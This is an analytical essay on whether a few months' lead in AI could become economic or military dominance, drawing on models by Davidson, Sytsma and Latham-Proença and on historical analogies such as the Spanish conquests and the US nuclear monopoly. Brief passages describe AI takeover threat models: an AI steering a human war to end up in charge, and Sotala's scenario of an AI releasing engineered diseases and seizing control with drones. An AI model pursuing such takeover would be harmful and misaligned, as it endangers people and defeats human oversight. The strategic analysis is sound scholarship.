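Leaders can also give up some of their lead on purpose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed that developers wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If everyone waited, progress would slow and the order would stay the same, but if only the leader waited, it would lose those days with every new model. Faisal also reports that in late November 2026, concerns about self-improvement led Anthropic to postpone training its next model by six weeks, which is half the lead in the example.

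### Why secrets might become easier to keep

Most secrets leak through people, and automated research would involve fewer people. Kokotajlo argues that almost no humans would know the important details, and that nobody can place a human spy in a workforce of AI systems. He also expects a developer deep into an intelligence explosion to be very hard to hack, since it would have the best AI available to defend its computers.

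There is some evidence for the last point. Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. After getting access, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. An AI company could likewise use its best model to fix bugs in its own systems before selling the model to anyone. But followers will have capable AI too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. A company also has to fix its old weaknesses before it can benefit, and a three-month lead doesn't leave much time for that.

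Davidson agrees with Kokotajlo that spying and hacking would decline, but thinks they account for only a small part of diffusion. Competitors probably learned more from OpenAI announcing and selling o1 than from any spy. If so, the leader would protect most of its secrets by publishing and selling less, and better security would protect only the rest. Companies have moved in this direction. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment.

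### What happens to the three-month lead

A simple model shows how much the length of the transition matters if followers keep catching up. Suppose a lead shrinks at a rate proportional to its size:

lead after time t = starting lead × e^(−t/τ)

τ is the *time constant*, the time it takes for the lead to fall to 37% of its starting size. If τ is 12 months, the lead halves about every eight months. A three-month lead is then 3 × e^(−0.5), or about 1.8 months, after six months. After five years it is 3 × e^(−5) months, or about 15 hours.

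If superintelligence is 10 progress-years beyond human-level AI, as in the illustration, the capability gap at the end of the six-month transition is 3 progress-years, instead of the 5 it would be if followers did no catching up. At the end of the five-year transition, the gap is practically zero, instead of half a progress-year. Only the result for the five-year transition depends much on τ.

| Time constant | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 5 years |
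|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 months | 6 minutes |
| 12 months | 1.8 months | 15 hours |
| 24 months | 2.3 months | 1 week |
| 48 months | 2.6 months | 26 days |

The 15-hour figure means that the original lead would no longer help anyone guess who was ahead. It is not a literal estimate, since ordinary luck would shift the lead by weeks in either direction.

The model also assumes that the follower would keep pace with the leader even without copying. A follower with fewer chips would not, so its lag grows through slower research while it shrinks through copying. If the lag would grow by g months each month without any copying, then at a steady pace of progress it settles at

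long-run lag = g × τ

This gives a rough way to estimate τ from current conditions. By Greenblatt's formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips and equal staff does its own research at 35% of the leader's pace, so g is 0.65. Chinese developers have stayed about two to seven months behind, which would put τ between 3 and 11 months. The formula covers only software progress and the true ratio of chips is uncertain, but 12 months looks like a reasonable estimate for τ, though followers may catch up faster than that.

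If AI then takes over the research, the same follower's pace falls to 10% and g rises to 0.9. With a τ of 12 months, its lag would settle at about 11 months. So during a five-year transition, a three-month lead would disappear if the follower had equal resources, but would more than triple if it had a tenth of the chips. Nearly all of that longer lead would come from the difference in chips.

### If copying speeds up too

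So far I have assumed that τ stays the same however fast AI improves. Kokotajlo thinks this is roughly right, again because leaks and spying depend on people. He argues that even if one country's research ran 100 times as fast as normal, the others would still need months to take its products apart and understand them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson doesn't see why AI would speed up invention but not imitation, since imitators do the same kind of work as inventors and start with more clues.

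Kokotajlo was imagining human engineers trying to copy a superintelligence, while Davidson was imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's. When Davidson made this clear, Kokotajlo agreed that such followers might copy almost 100 times as fast. Followers copy faster when they have better AI, and the leader's AI helps them only if they can use it.

The next table shows how this affects the six-month transition, in which research runs at ten times its present pace of about two progress-years per year.

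| Speed of copying | Time constant | Lead after 6 months | Capability gap, in progress-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 12 months | 1.8 months | 3 |
| 3 times as fast | 4 months | 20 days | 1.1 |
| 10 times as fast | 1.2 months | 15 hours | 0.03 |

The last row has the same 15 hours as the five-year transition. This is because followers close the same share of the lead per progress-year if copying speeds up exactly as much as research, whether the 10 progress-years take six months or five years. A short transition would then not protect the leader. Much of the case that a three-month lead is valuable therefore depends on the assumption that copying speeds up less than research.

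Copying would probably be slower at first, because the follower in the example doesn't automate its research until about the third month and until then copies at roughly the present speed. If it copies ten times as fast from then on, the lead is 2.3 months at the halfway point and about six days, or a third of a progress-year, at the end. That gap is small, but to reach it the follower has to train or adjust its models within weeks, and it needs something to copy. Superb engineers can't learn from a model they can't use or from unpublished research, so a leader that sells little and guards its weights well could keep τ long even against very capable AI.

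Secrecy can't stop a follower from rediscovering the leader's ideas, and the follower will rediscover them faster as its own research speeds up. A follower with as many chips as the leader would find most of the same ideas within about three months of the leader, however well the leader kept its secrets. A follower with a tenth as many chips would take far longer, and would depend on the leader's mistakes to catch up.

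## When economic feedback widens a lead over several years

A three-month lead would almost disappear during a five-year transition if the follower had as many chips as the leader. But that calculation covered only AI research, and five years is long enough for AI to change how fast whole economies grow. If the leader got richer sooner and spent the money on more AI and chips, its lead might grow.

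The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, describes how most economies grew at a similarly slow rate for centuries until the Industrial Revolution, when the industrializing countries pulled away. Cunningham and colleagues think similar feedback is plainly already happening inside individual AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for better models. They think this feedback could speed up AI before it has much effect on GDP.

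Davidson and Sytsma have each modeled what such feedback would do to a lead between countries. Davidson asks whether one economy could outgrow all the others. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead keeps widening by itself.

### Why the largest economy might outgrow the rest

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and those that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that this could change once AI and robots can do cognitive and physical work. A rich country can't quickly turn money into more workers today, but it could then buy machines to do the work and use the income from their output to buy more machines. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that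 most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much.

On Davidson's hyperbolic curve, described earlier, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose two economies produce 60% and 40% of the world's output, and they neither trade with nor copy each other.

| Growth of the larger economy | Growth of the smaller one in the same time | Larger economy's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
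| None yet | None yet | 60% |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 86% |
| 100 times | 2.9 times | 98% |

Both economies had the technology from the beginning, so the larger one wins here because it started larger. In this argument, being first to human-level AI helps only if it makes the leader's economy bigger before the others start using it.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries that trade freely grow more as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded with each other and had the same AI, they would outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

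Davidson thinks an AI lead could get the United States there. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. (Eight times a quarter is more than the whole world, so the comparison has to be with everyone else's output: 25 to 75 becomes 200 to 75.)

But a three-month lead would not be enough for one country to outproduce the rest of the world. Suppose AI makes the American economy grow by 30% a year while every other economy stands still. The American share of world output would rise from 25% to only 26% after three months, and would take a little over four years to reach half. A bloc is a more realistic way to get a majority. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so staying together would matter more to them than being a few months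 ahead.

The second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes machines that chip factories depend on, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make them itself. Davidson considers a case in which a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. Each country's share of total output stays the same, so a leader with more than half could still outgrow the rest. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output were about to double every year or faster, a short period of slow growth would matter little.

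This answer holds only if the break hurts everyone about equally. If a leader with 60% of world output lost more than a third of its output while the others lost nothing, it would no longer be the largest economy. This is a risk for a country that depends on a few foreign suppliers for its chips.

### How physical technology spreads

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades, largely by adopting technology that already existed. A government can try to keep an AI model's weights secret, but anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to study how it works.

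The leader also has good reasons to help other countries build things, because it would have plenty of AI to do the thinking but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are abroad. Davidson imagines American AI teaching workers in a German factory to make better robots. The AI company earns money from this, but the robots are in Germany, where they can build the next generation. If several American companies compete for the work, the factory's owners may keep most of the gains. The US government could forbid such deals, but this would make the US poorer in the short run and send customers to Chinese AI companies.

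Physical technology has not spread evenly in the past, though. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries new technologies reached poor countries with less and less delay, but the gap in how intensively countries used them grew. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, the grantmaker Latham-Proença (2026) models poor countries automating the same tasks as rich ones, but a fixed number of years later. In his model, this lag widens the income gap while growth in the rich countries is accelerating, just as a fixed lead in time widens the gap in capability.

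The accompanying post, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, explains why the lag might be long. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run and replaces one worker. In Seattle it saves the employer $15,000, because the worker costs $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, a worker costs $2,000, so the robot loses $48,000. The lag lasts until machines become cheap enough:

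lag = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(the country's cost disadvantage)

If machine costs halve every three years and a country's ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times as high as in the leading economies, the country automates about ten years after they do. Latham-Proença uses ten years as his central estimate of this lag. If the leading economies take 15 years to automate, the lag leaves incomes in the developing world at about a fifth of what they would have been without it.

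This probably has little bearing on a race between the United States and China. China's wages are much higher than Malawi's, it already has many factories full of robots, and Latham-Proença counts it among the leading economies. Both countries could widen their lead over most of the world without the gap between them growing.

### Would anyone block diffusion on purpose?

The last objection Davidson considers is that forming one bloc sets a precedent for forming a smaller one within it. If 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that they might take the risk anyway, share an ideology that holds them together, or use AI to make binding promises. A single country could also rely on its government to stop any part from breaking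 away. That last answer is strong, but it doesn't help a bloc of countries, which the United States would need if it couldn't reach half of world output by itself.

Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any country would make the effort or whether it would work. He thinks the most likely version is a group led by the United States that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Another version is a small group that has seized power in a coup and uses obedient AI to run the economy.

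Kokotajlo replied that a six-month lead might be enough without any such policy. He thought that if takeoff went as it does in AI 2027, even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. It would sell drugs, films, software and advice, and spend the proceeds on materials and factories for making robots. By the time its rivals had similar AI, it would have more than half the capital that mattered for further growth.

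Davidson doubted that industry could grow so quickly. He also pointed out that the leader would need companies such as ASML, which could refuse a bad deal, wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML or hire its suppliers. Davidson agreed that this was possible but expected it to take many months.

Davidson supposes that a single company acquires $1 trillion worth of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To match the rest of the world, the company would have to double its capital almost nine times before a rival gets equally good AI.

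| Time before a rival catches up | Required doubling time |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 3 weeks |
| 3 months | 10 days |

Davidson had estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AI reached human level. He later accepted that the estimate should start from the end of a software intelligence explosion, when better AI might build things much faster. That made the company's success more plausible to him, but he still thought it would probably fail.

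Kokotajlo's reply therefore applies mainly to short transitions. In the five-year version of the example, the follower's AI is nearly as good as the leader's throughout, so the leader never has six months in which it alone can build an advanced robot economy.

### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's argument depends on one economy being larger, whereas Sytsma starts with two economies that may be equally large and tracks three gaps between them. A *decisive economic advantage* exists when feedback among these gaps keeps widening the leader's lead faster than the follower can narrow it by copying and investing. This advantage does not by itself give the leader power to command anyone.

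| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How good the AI is | Experience from using AI (β), and AI that improves AI | Copying |
| Deployment | How much of the economy's work AI does | Better technology (ρ) | Adoption by the follower, or a shortage of hardware |
| Hardware | Capacity to run AI | Higher income, some of which pays for hardware (μ) | Investment by the follower and the spread of suppliers |

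The letters in brackets are the strengths of the feedback. Three more numbers, λx for technology, λz for deployment and λh for hardware, are the rates at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A λx of −0.14 means that copying alone would halve the technology gap in five years. If λx is positive, the gap grows by itself, because better AI speeds up the leader's progress by more than copying helps the follower catch up. Sytsma counts this case as an intelligence explosion.

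The gaps together determine the difference in income per person:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

All the gaps are natural logarithms, so 0 means equality, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. Capital here means ordinary buildings and machines. With "fast capital", investors build these wherever AI has made them productive, and the capital gap immediately matches the productivity gap. With "slow capital", the capital gap takes years to catch up, which delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't prevent it.

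Much interest in the model comes from what happens when λx is negative, so that copying steadily erodes the leader's technology. The lead can still grow if the leader learns enough from using AI widely. Suppose hardware is plentiful. A technology gap increases deployment at rate ρ until adoption by the follower balances the effect, which happens when the deployment gap is ρ/|λz| times the technology gap. Deployment then adds to the technology gap at a rate of βρ/|λz|, while copying reduces it at a rate of |λx|. The lead grows if the first rate is larger, or

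β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. If each gap would shrink at 20% a year on its own, the right-hand side is 0.04. The left-hand side is 0.09 when β and ρ are both 0.3, so the lead grows, but only 0.01 when both are 0.1, so the lead fades. Nobody has measured β or ρ for AI at this level, and Sytsma lets each take any value from 0 to 1.

A flywheel soon runs short of chips, data centers or electricity. This limits deployment, but it can also protect the leader, which has more income to spend on hardware. The condition for a growing lead becomes

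β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

Sytsma's range for μ runs from 0.003, meant to represent today's spending on AI infrastructure of a few tenths of a percent of GDP, to 0.1, meant to represent a wartime mobilization at 10% of GDP. If λx is −0.15 and λh is −0.25, both near the middle of their ranges for a shrinking gap, the required β is about 0.23 when μ is 0.1, but about 12 when μ is 0.003, which is far above any value in the model. So this path to dominance requires the leader to put several percent of its GDP into AI hardware for years.

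### Where the self-reinforcing term comes from

The largest value of λx matters most for the results, and Sytsma derives it from the estimates of Eth and Davidson. Their six-month doubling time for software is a growth rate of ln 2 ÷ 0.5, or about 1.4 a year. Their estimate for automated research makes this 3 to 6 times as fast, and Sytsma takes 4. Subtracting the original pace leaves an extra 3 × 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress improves technology in the broad sense used in the model, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives as a lasting gap after copying:

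0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.5. The half has some support from studies of past AI progress, but the quarter is an assumption, and halving it would halve the result.

There are two more reasons to be cautious about this calculation. It assumes that only the leader has automated its research, but in the example the follower does so three months later. It also treats λx as the amount by which the logarithmic gap widens each year, whereas the model multiplies λx by the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. If the ratio is lower, the lead grows more slowly in the model than in the calculation, and if it is higher, the lead grows faster.

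### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, each run covering 20 years, with random values for most of the inputs. A lead in these runs is a period of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months in which the leader gets an outside boost to all three gaps, after which the boost fades. The lead in the example was instead measured in clock time. Before counting any feedback, a boost in the middle of Sytsma's range would make the leader's technology about 13% better after three months and 2.7 times as good after 24.

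| Length of boost | Gaps shrink: fast / slow capital | Income gap reaches 100-fold: fast / slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold after 20 years. It was often still small, with the leader's income on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

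A longer boost makes a 100-fold gap more common, but the share of runs in which the two economies converge stays between 20% and 24%. This is because every gap in the model changes in proportion to the existing gaps, so a boost eight times as long creates a larger starting gap but doesn't change whether the feedback widens or narrows it. A simplified version with only one gap shows this, starting from the 13% and 2.7-fold advantages above and giving the leader's advantage as a ratio.

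| Net growth of the gap per year | 3-month boost, after 5 years | 3-month boost, after 20 years | 24-month boost, after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −14% | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.06 |
| +5% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 15 |
| +10% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1,600 |

The sign of the feedback, rather than the length of the boost, determines whether the advantage grows or fades. The first column shows that the advantage is still modest after five years in all three cases. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter essay in which Sytsma summarizes the results, reports a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest runs took about three years. Most of the widening would therefore come after a five-year transition had ended.

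These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the model's inputs, so they can't be read as probabilities, such as a 46% chance that a three-month lead produces a 100-fold income gap. He drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive, and in this model a positive λx always makes the lead grow. His choice of range therefore determined most of the divergence. If the range had ended at 0.20 instead, the same arithmetic implies that about a third of runs would have converged, rather than a fifth. He also made every value in a range equally likely and every input independent of the others.

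Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 were self-reinforcing (had a positive λx). The hardware loop produced 80 of the others and the flywheel produced 2. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λx and 1,500 a negative one, so a 100-fold gap appeared in roughly 78% of the self-reinforcing runs and 5% of the rest. In this model, economic feedback without an intelligence explosion can produce dominance, but rarely within 20 years.

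### What the follower can do late

Sytsma also tested two policies for a follower that waits to act until the leader's income is five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its access to hardware. "Ecosystem containment" discourages third countries from adopting the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below 100-fold in runs where it would otherwise have reached that size.

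| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Once advances in technology speed up further advances, limiting the leader's hardware and sales leaves the main source of growth in place, and even strict limits delay the 100-fold gap by only about a year. Acting earlier helps, but strict limits still work only about a quarter of the time. If the lead comes from other feedback, limits can break the loop even late.

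Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. This fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the others. In the other runs, tripling the strength of a late intervention raised its success rate from 30% to 93%. The follower also may not have these options. The United States can restrict China's chips because it and its allies control much of the supply. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income would have less influence over suppliers, and the model includes no penalty for trying.

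Sytsma says the model simplifies a great deal. It assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and never escapes control. In an appendix that drops the assumption of complete replacement, decisive economic advantage is still possible, though its timing could change. The model also assumes that the strengths of the feedback stay constant for 20 years. If copying got easier as the gap widened, because there was more to copy, the gap could level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

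The absence of trade in goods and services is a more serious limitation. Davidson's German factory would raise the follower's income and put robots on its territory, but in Sytsma's model the leader's success never directly benefits the follower. A low λx or λz can approximate some of this benefit, but it can't represent who owns or taxes the factory. The model is most informative about two blocs that have mostly stopped trading with each other, so it fits the United States and China in advanced chips much better than the United States and Germany.

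## How large a gap would let the leader overpower its rivals

A decisive economic advantage would make the leader much richer than its rivals, but they could still refuse to obey it. To rule them, the leader would have to defeat them or convince them that it could. The lead in AI this would require is uncertain, partly because people have different kinds of threshold in mind.

### A level or a distance

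Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader in an AI race may need a large lead to dominate its rivals, such as having AI at level 30 when they are at level 15. If AI improves in small steps, no single step is likely to let the leader dominate. Many people who expect the winner of the race to dominate seem to assume otherwise, that some level of AI beats everything below it, even the level just below.

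Suppose again that superintelligence is 10 progress-years beyond human-level AI and that followers close none of the gap. Suppose also, for illustration, that a 3 progress-year lead is enough to overpower rivals. The table shows how far ahead a three-month lead would then put the leader.

| Threshold | Six-month transition | Five-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute: superintelligence beats anything weaker | Leader can dominate for 3 months | Leader can dominate for 3 months |
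| Relative: the leader must be 3 progress-years ahead | Leader can dominate for about 5½ months | Leader can never dominate |

The length of the transition determines whether the leader could overpower its rivals if the threshold is relative, but makes no difference if it is absolute. In the six-month case, the gap passes 3 progress-years within two months of the leader reaching human level. It falls below 3 again about a month after the leader reaches superintelligence, if the leader stops improving there. If followers copy as fast as they do now, the gap at the end of the transition is only about 3 progress-years, so the leader might or might not be able to overpower them.

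The absolute view is hard to believe in the five-year case, where the follower's AI is 95% of the way to superintelligence. People chose where to set that threshold, and nothing special need happen when an AI crosses it. But the size of the lead can't be all that matters either, since a chess program fifteen years ahead of its rivals gives nobody power over a country. The leader's AI probably has to be good enough to change the outcome of a war, and far enough ahead that the rival's AI can't stop it from doing so.

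Nobody knows how large that distance is. If each of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's levels were one progress-year, a gap of 15 levels would be longer than the whole transition, and a three-month lead would be too small in both versions of the example. If each level were a third of a progress-year, the same gap would be 5 progress-years, exactly what the three-month lead produces in the six-month version.

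### The Spanish conquests

*Superintelligence Strategy* is a 2025 policy proposal by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. It suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 when he captured the Inca emperor in 1532. A participant in Grace's reading group pointed out that this kind of victory happened twice, so it was probably not a fluke.

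Other participants replied that the Spanish had help from tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies, who fought beside Cortés, and from smallpox, which reached the capital before the final siege. The Aztecs had driven the Spanish out of the city in 1520 and inflicted heavy losses, so guns, steel and horses were not enough by themselves.

Kokotajlo answered that AI would have allies too. He suggested that an AI takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. This is a good reply about allies, because a leader that can tip the balance among existing powers needs a much smaller gap than one that has to fight them all. An AI would have more trouble finding a substitute for disease, which killed enormous numbers of people on one side without the Spanish planning it. The technological gap was also huge, since the Aztecs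 had no iron weapons, which people in Europe and Asia had used for more than two thousand years.

The American war in Afghanistan comes closer to the thirty-year gap in Kokotajlo's argument about gradual takeoffs. In 2001 many of the Taliban's heavy weapons were left over from the Soviet war of the 1980s. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites this defeat and the one in Vietnam in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he argues that even an unchallenged lead in technology doesn't always bring political control. A leader may need a much larger gap to govern a country that resists than to beat its army.

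### The American nuclear monopoly

Between July 1945 and August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not come to dominate its rivals, despite this four-year lead in the most powerful weapon ever built. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One explanation is that the United States had very few bombs, about nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and needed bombers to deliver them. The Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A commenter in the reading group thought that losing some cities to atomic bombs would not have crippled it and might have led Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. If this is right, the gap was too small for the United States to overpower the Soviet Union.

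Winter-Levy puts more weight on restraint. American leaders thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want to start another war. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. If restraint was the main reason the United States did not attack, its lead may have been large enough to overpower the Soviet Union, and a more ruthless leader might have used it.

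Uncertainty also played a part, because the United States couldn't be sure that an attack would succeed and didn't know how long its monopoly would last. In mid-1949, American intelligence analysts thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but it came that August. Another commenter applied Bostrom's point that people are averse to risk, arguing that a government with an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not take the gamble, though an AI that cared only about expected results might.

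These explanations support each other. Restraint was easy while bombs were scarce and victory was doubtful, and by the time the United States had hundreds of bombs, the Soviet Union had its own. The small arsenal seems most relevant to AI. The United States built its first bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but what it could threaten at any moment depended on how many bombs it had.

### What a small project would need

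A company is in a weaker position than the United States was in 1945. Christiano estimated that a billion-dollar team would need a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outproduce the rest of the world. A reader objected that a project needs only to beat the world's armies, or to steal faster than others can produce.

Christiano answered in the same discussion that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The world now spends close to $3 trillion a year on its armed forces, so a company with a budget of $100 billion would need a jump of about thirtyfold to match that spending. At recent rates, a gap of 5 progress-years makes AI software about 100,000 times as efficient, but it doesn't multiply a company's drones, soldiers or factories by the same factor.

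Christiano thought the project could gain resources by theft only if it were better at stealing than everyone else was at stopping it. AI also seemed better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in people and equipment. Christiano therefore thought a company that grew rich from AI was more likely to have its property taken by force than to take anyone else's. The main exception was a sudden change in which resources matter. If the ability to do AI research suddenly came to make up most of the world's wealth, a company that started with 0.01% of all resources might end up with 90%.

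In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Kaj Sotala asked which abilities an AI needs to win, rather than how intelligent it must be overall. It may need only one form of attack that overpowers the defenses against it, and moderate skill in production and logistics. In Sotala's example, an AI spreads engineered diseases and then takes over what is left with drones from factories it bought legally.

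Attack may well be easier than defense, because the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. So a fairly small edge in one area could be enough for an AI to win, and it could get that edge without a fast takeoff. Sotala adds that the AI has to be able to rebuild afterwards, which it can't do if it depends on power stations that people run, and that the attack has to spare whatever the AI needs.

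A plague would be much less useful to a government or company, since it could spread back to its own people. Sotala's route therefore fits an AI acting for itself better than one under a human leader. For a country, the nearest equivalent is a cyberattack that shuts down a rival's power grid and communications. The lead that mattered would then be the lead in cyberattack capability, which may differ from the lead in AI research.

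### From better AI to better weapons

Most other ways of using AI against a state take time. In *Engines of Power* (2021), Ding and Dafoe studied how *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power, electricity and computers, change the balance between armies. Unlike a new weapon, which has a fairly narrow use, such a technology improves hundreds of things, but each improvement needs other inventions, trained people and new ways of organizing work.

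Electricity is their main case. Factories got their first industrial dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. Simply replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Military uses also spread gradually, from searchlights and telegraphs to radio and electrically controlled guns. By 1914, about half the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns from one central position.

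Ding and Dafoe argue that armies gain most from new technology when they have a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its armed forces could not make full use of the technology. This also weakens Kokotajlo's scenario in which the Germany of 1939 attacks the world of 1910. German tanks would have beaten anything they met, but the industry of 1910 might not have produced enough fuel for them.

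On this account, a three-month lead in AI is a poor measure of military power, because a country also needs engineers, data centers and factories that can turn designs into large numbers of weapons. The United States has more chips than China, but China makes most of the world's small drones.

AI might shorten the delay. If it made every part of the process ten times as fast, electricity's fifty years would become five. A hundredfold speed-up would cut them to six months, which is still twice the lead in the example. The comparison with electricity somewhat overstates the delay, because armies already have computers and networks. Even so, the leader would need a very large speed-up in factories and armies, as well as in research, for a three-month lead to give it much advantage.

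### Why nuclear weapons are hard to neutralize

Some of the leader's likely rivals already have weapons that could destroy it. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that these weapons limit what any AI lead can achieve. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, but they have had little success in making it do things it strongly opposes.

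Deterrence depends on a *second-strike capability*, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. The leader could remove it by destroying all the rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the rival launches.

To destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal, the leader would have to find submarines in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar hardly works under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the rival can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false signals. Missiles on trucks are easier to find, since AI is good at searching satellite images. But the rival can hide the trucks under netting, build decoys or move them faster, none of which requires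 advanced AI.

Destroying almost all of a rival's nuclear forces would not be enough. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Chance of destroying all 110 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. In practice the weapons' chances of survival would be linked, because one countermeasure unknown to the attacker could save many of them at once. The attacker can't rule out such a countermeasure with a realistic test, since a rehearsal against the real targets might look like the start of the attack.

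Cutting communications between a rival's leaders and its nuclear forces would also be difficult. Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to help an attacker disrupt communications, perhaps by delaying a response while other forces look for the weapons.

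Missile-defense interceptors have less than half an hour to pick out the real warheads among the decoys and hit them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy mentions plans for an American system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Lalwani asks whether a president would launch hundreds of warheads because an AI system claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was. A president probably would not if the alternative were only to stay in a tense competition. In her summary of the interview, Luisa Rodriguez says that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes.

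A leader that could destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons would gain power over that rival, though well short of complete domination. Some strategists, and for a long time the US government, have held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the leader expected to lose fewer cities in retaliation, it might make threats that it would not dare to make today, and the rival might give way.

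### Whether superintelligence could get around these obstacles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, rather than as one more weapon. They say it could give a state *subnuclear dominance*, which means it could overpower its rivals with tools such as cyberweapons and advanced drones while its rivals' nuclear deterrents still worked. It could also give a state a *strategic monopoly*, which would defeat those deterrents too. Only a strategic monopoly clearly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

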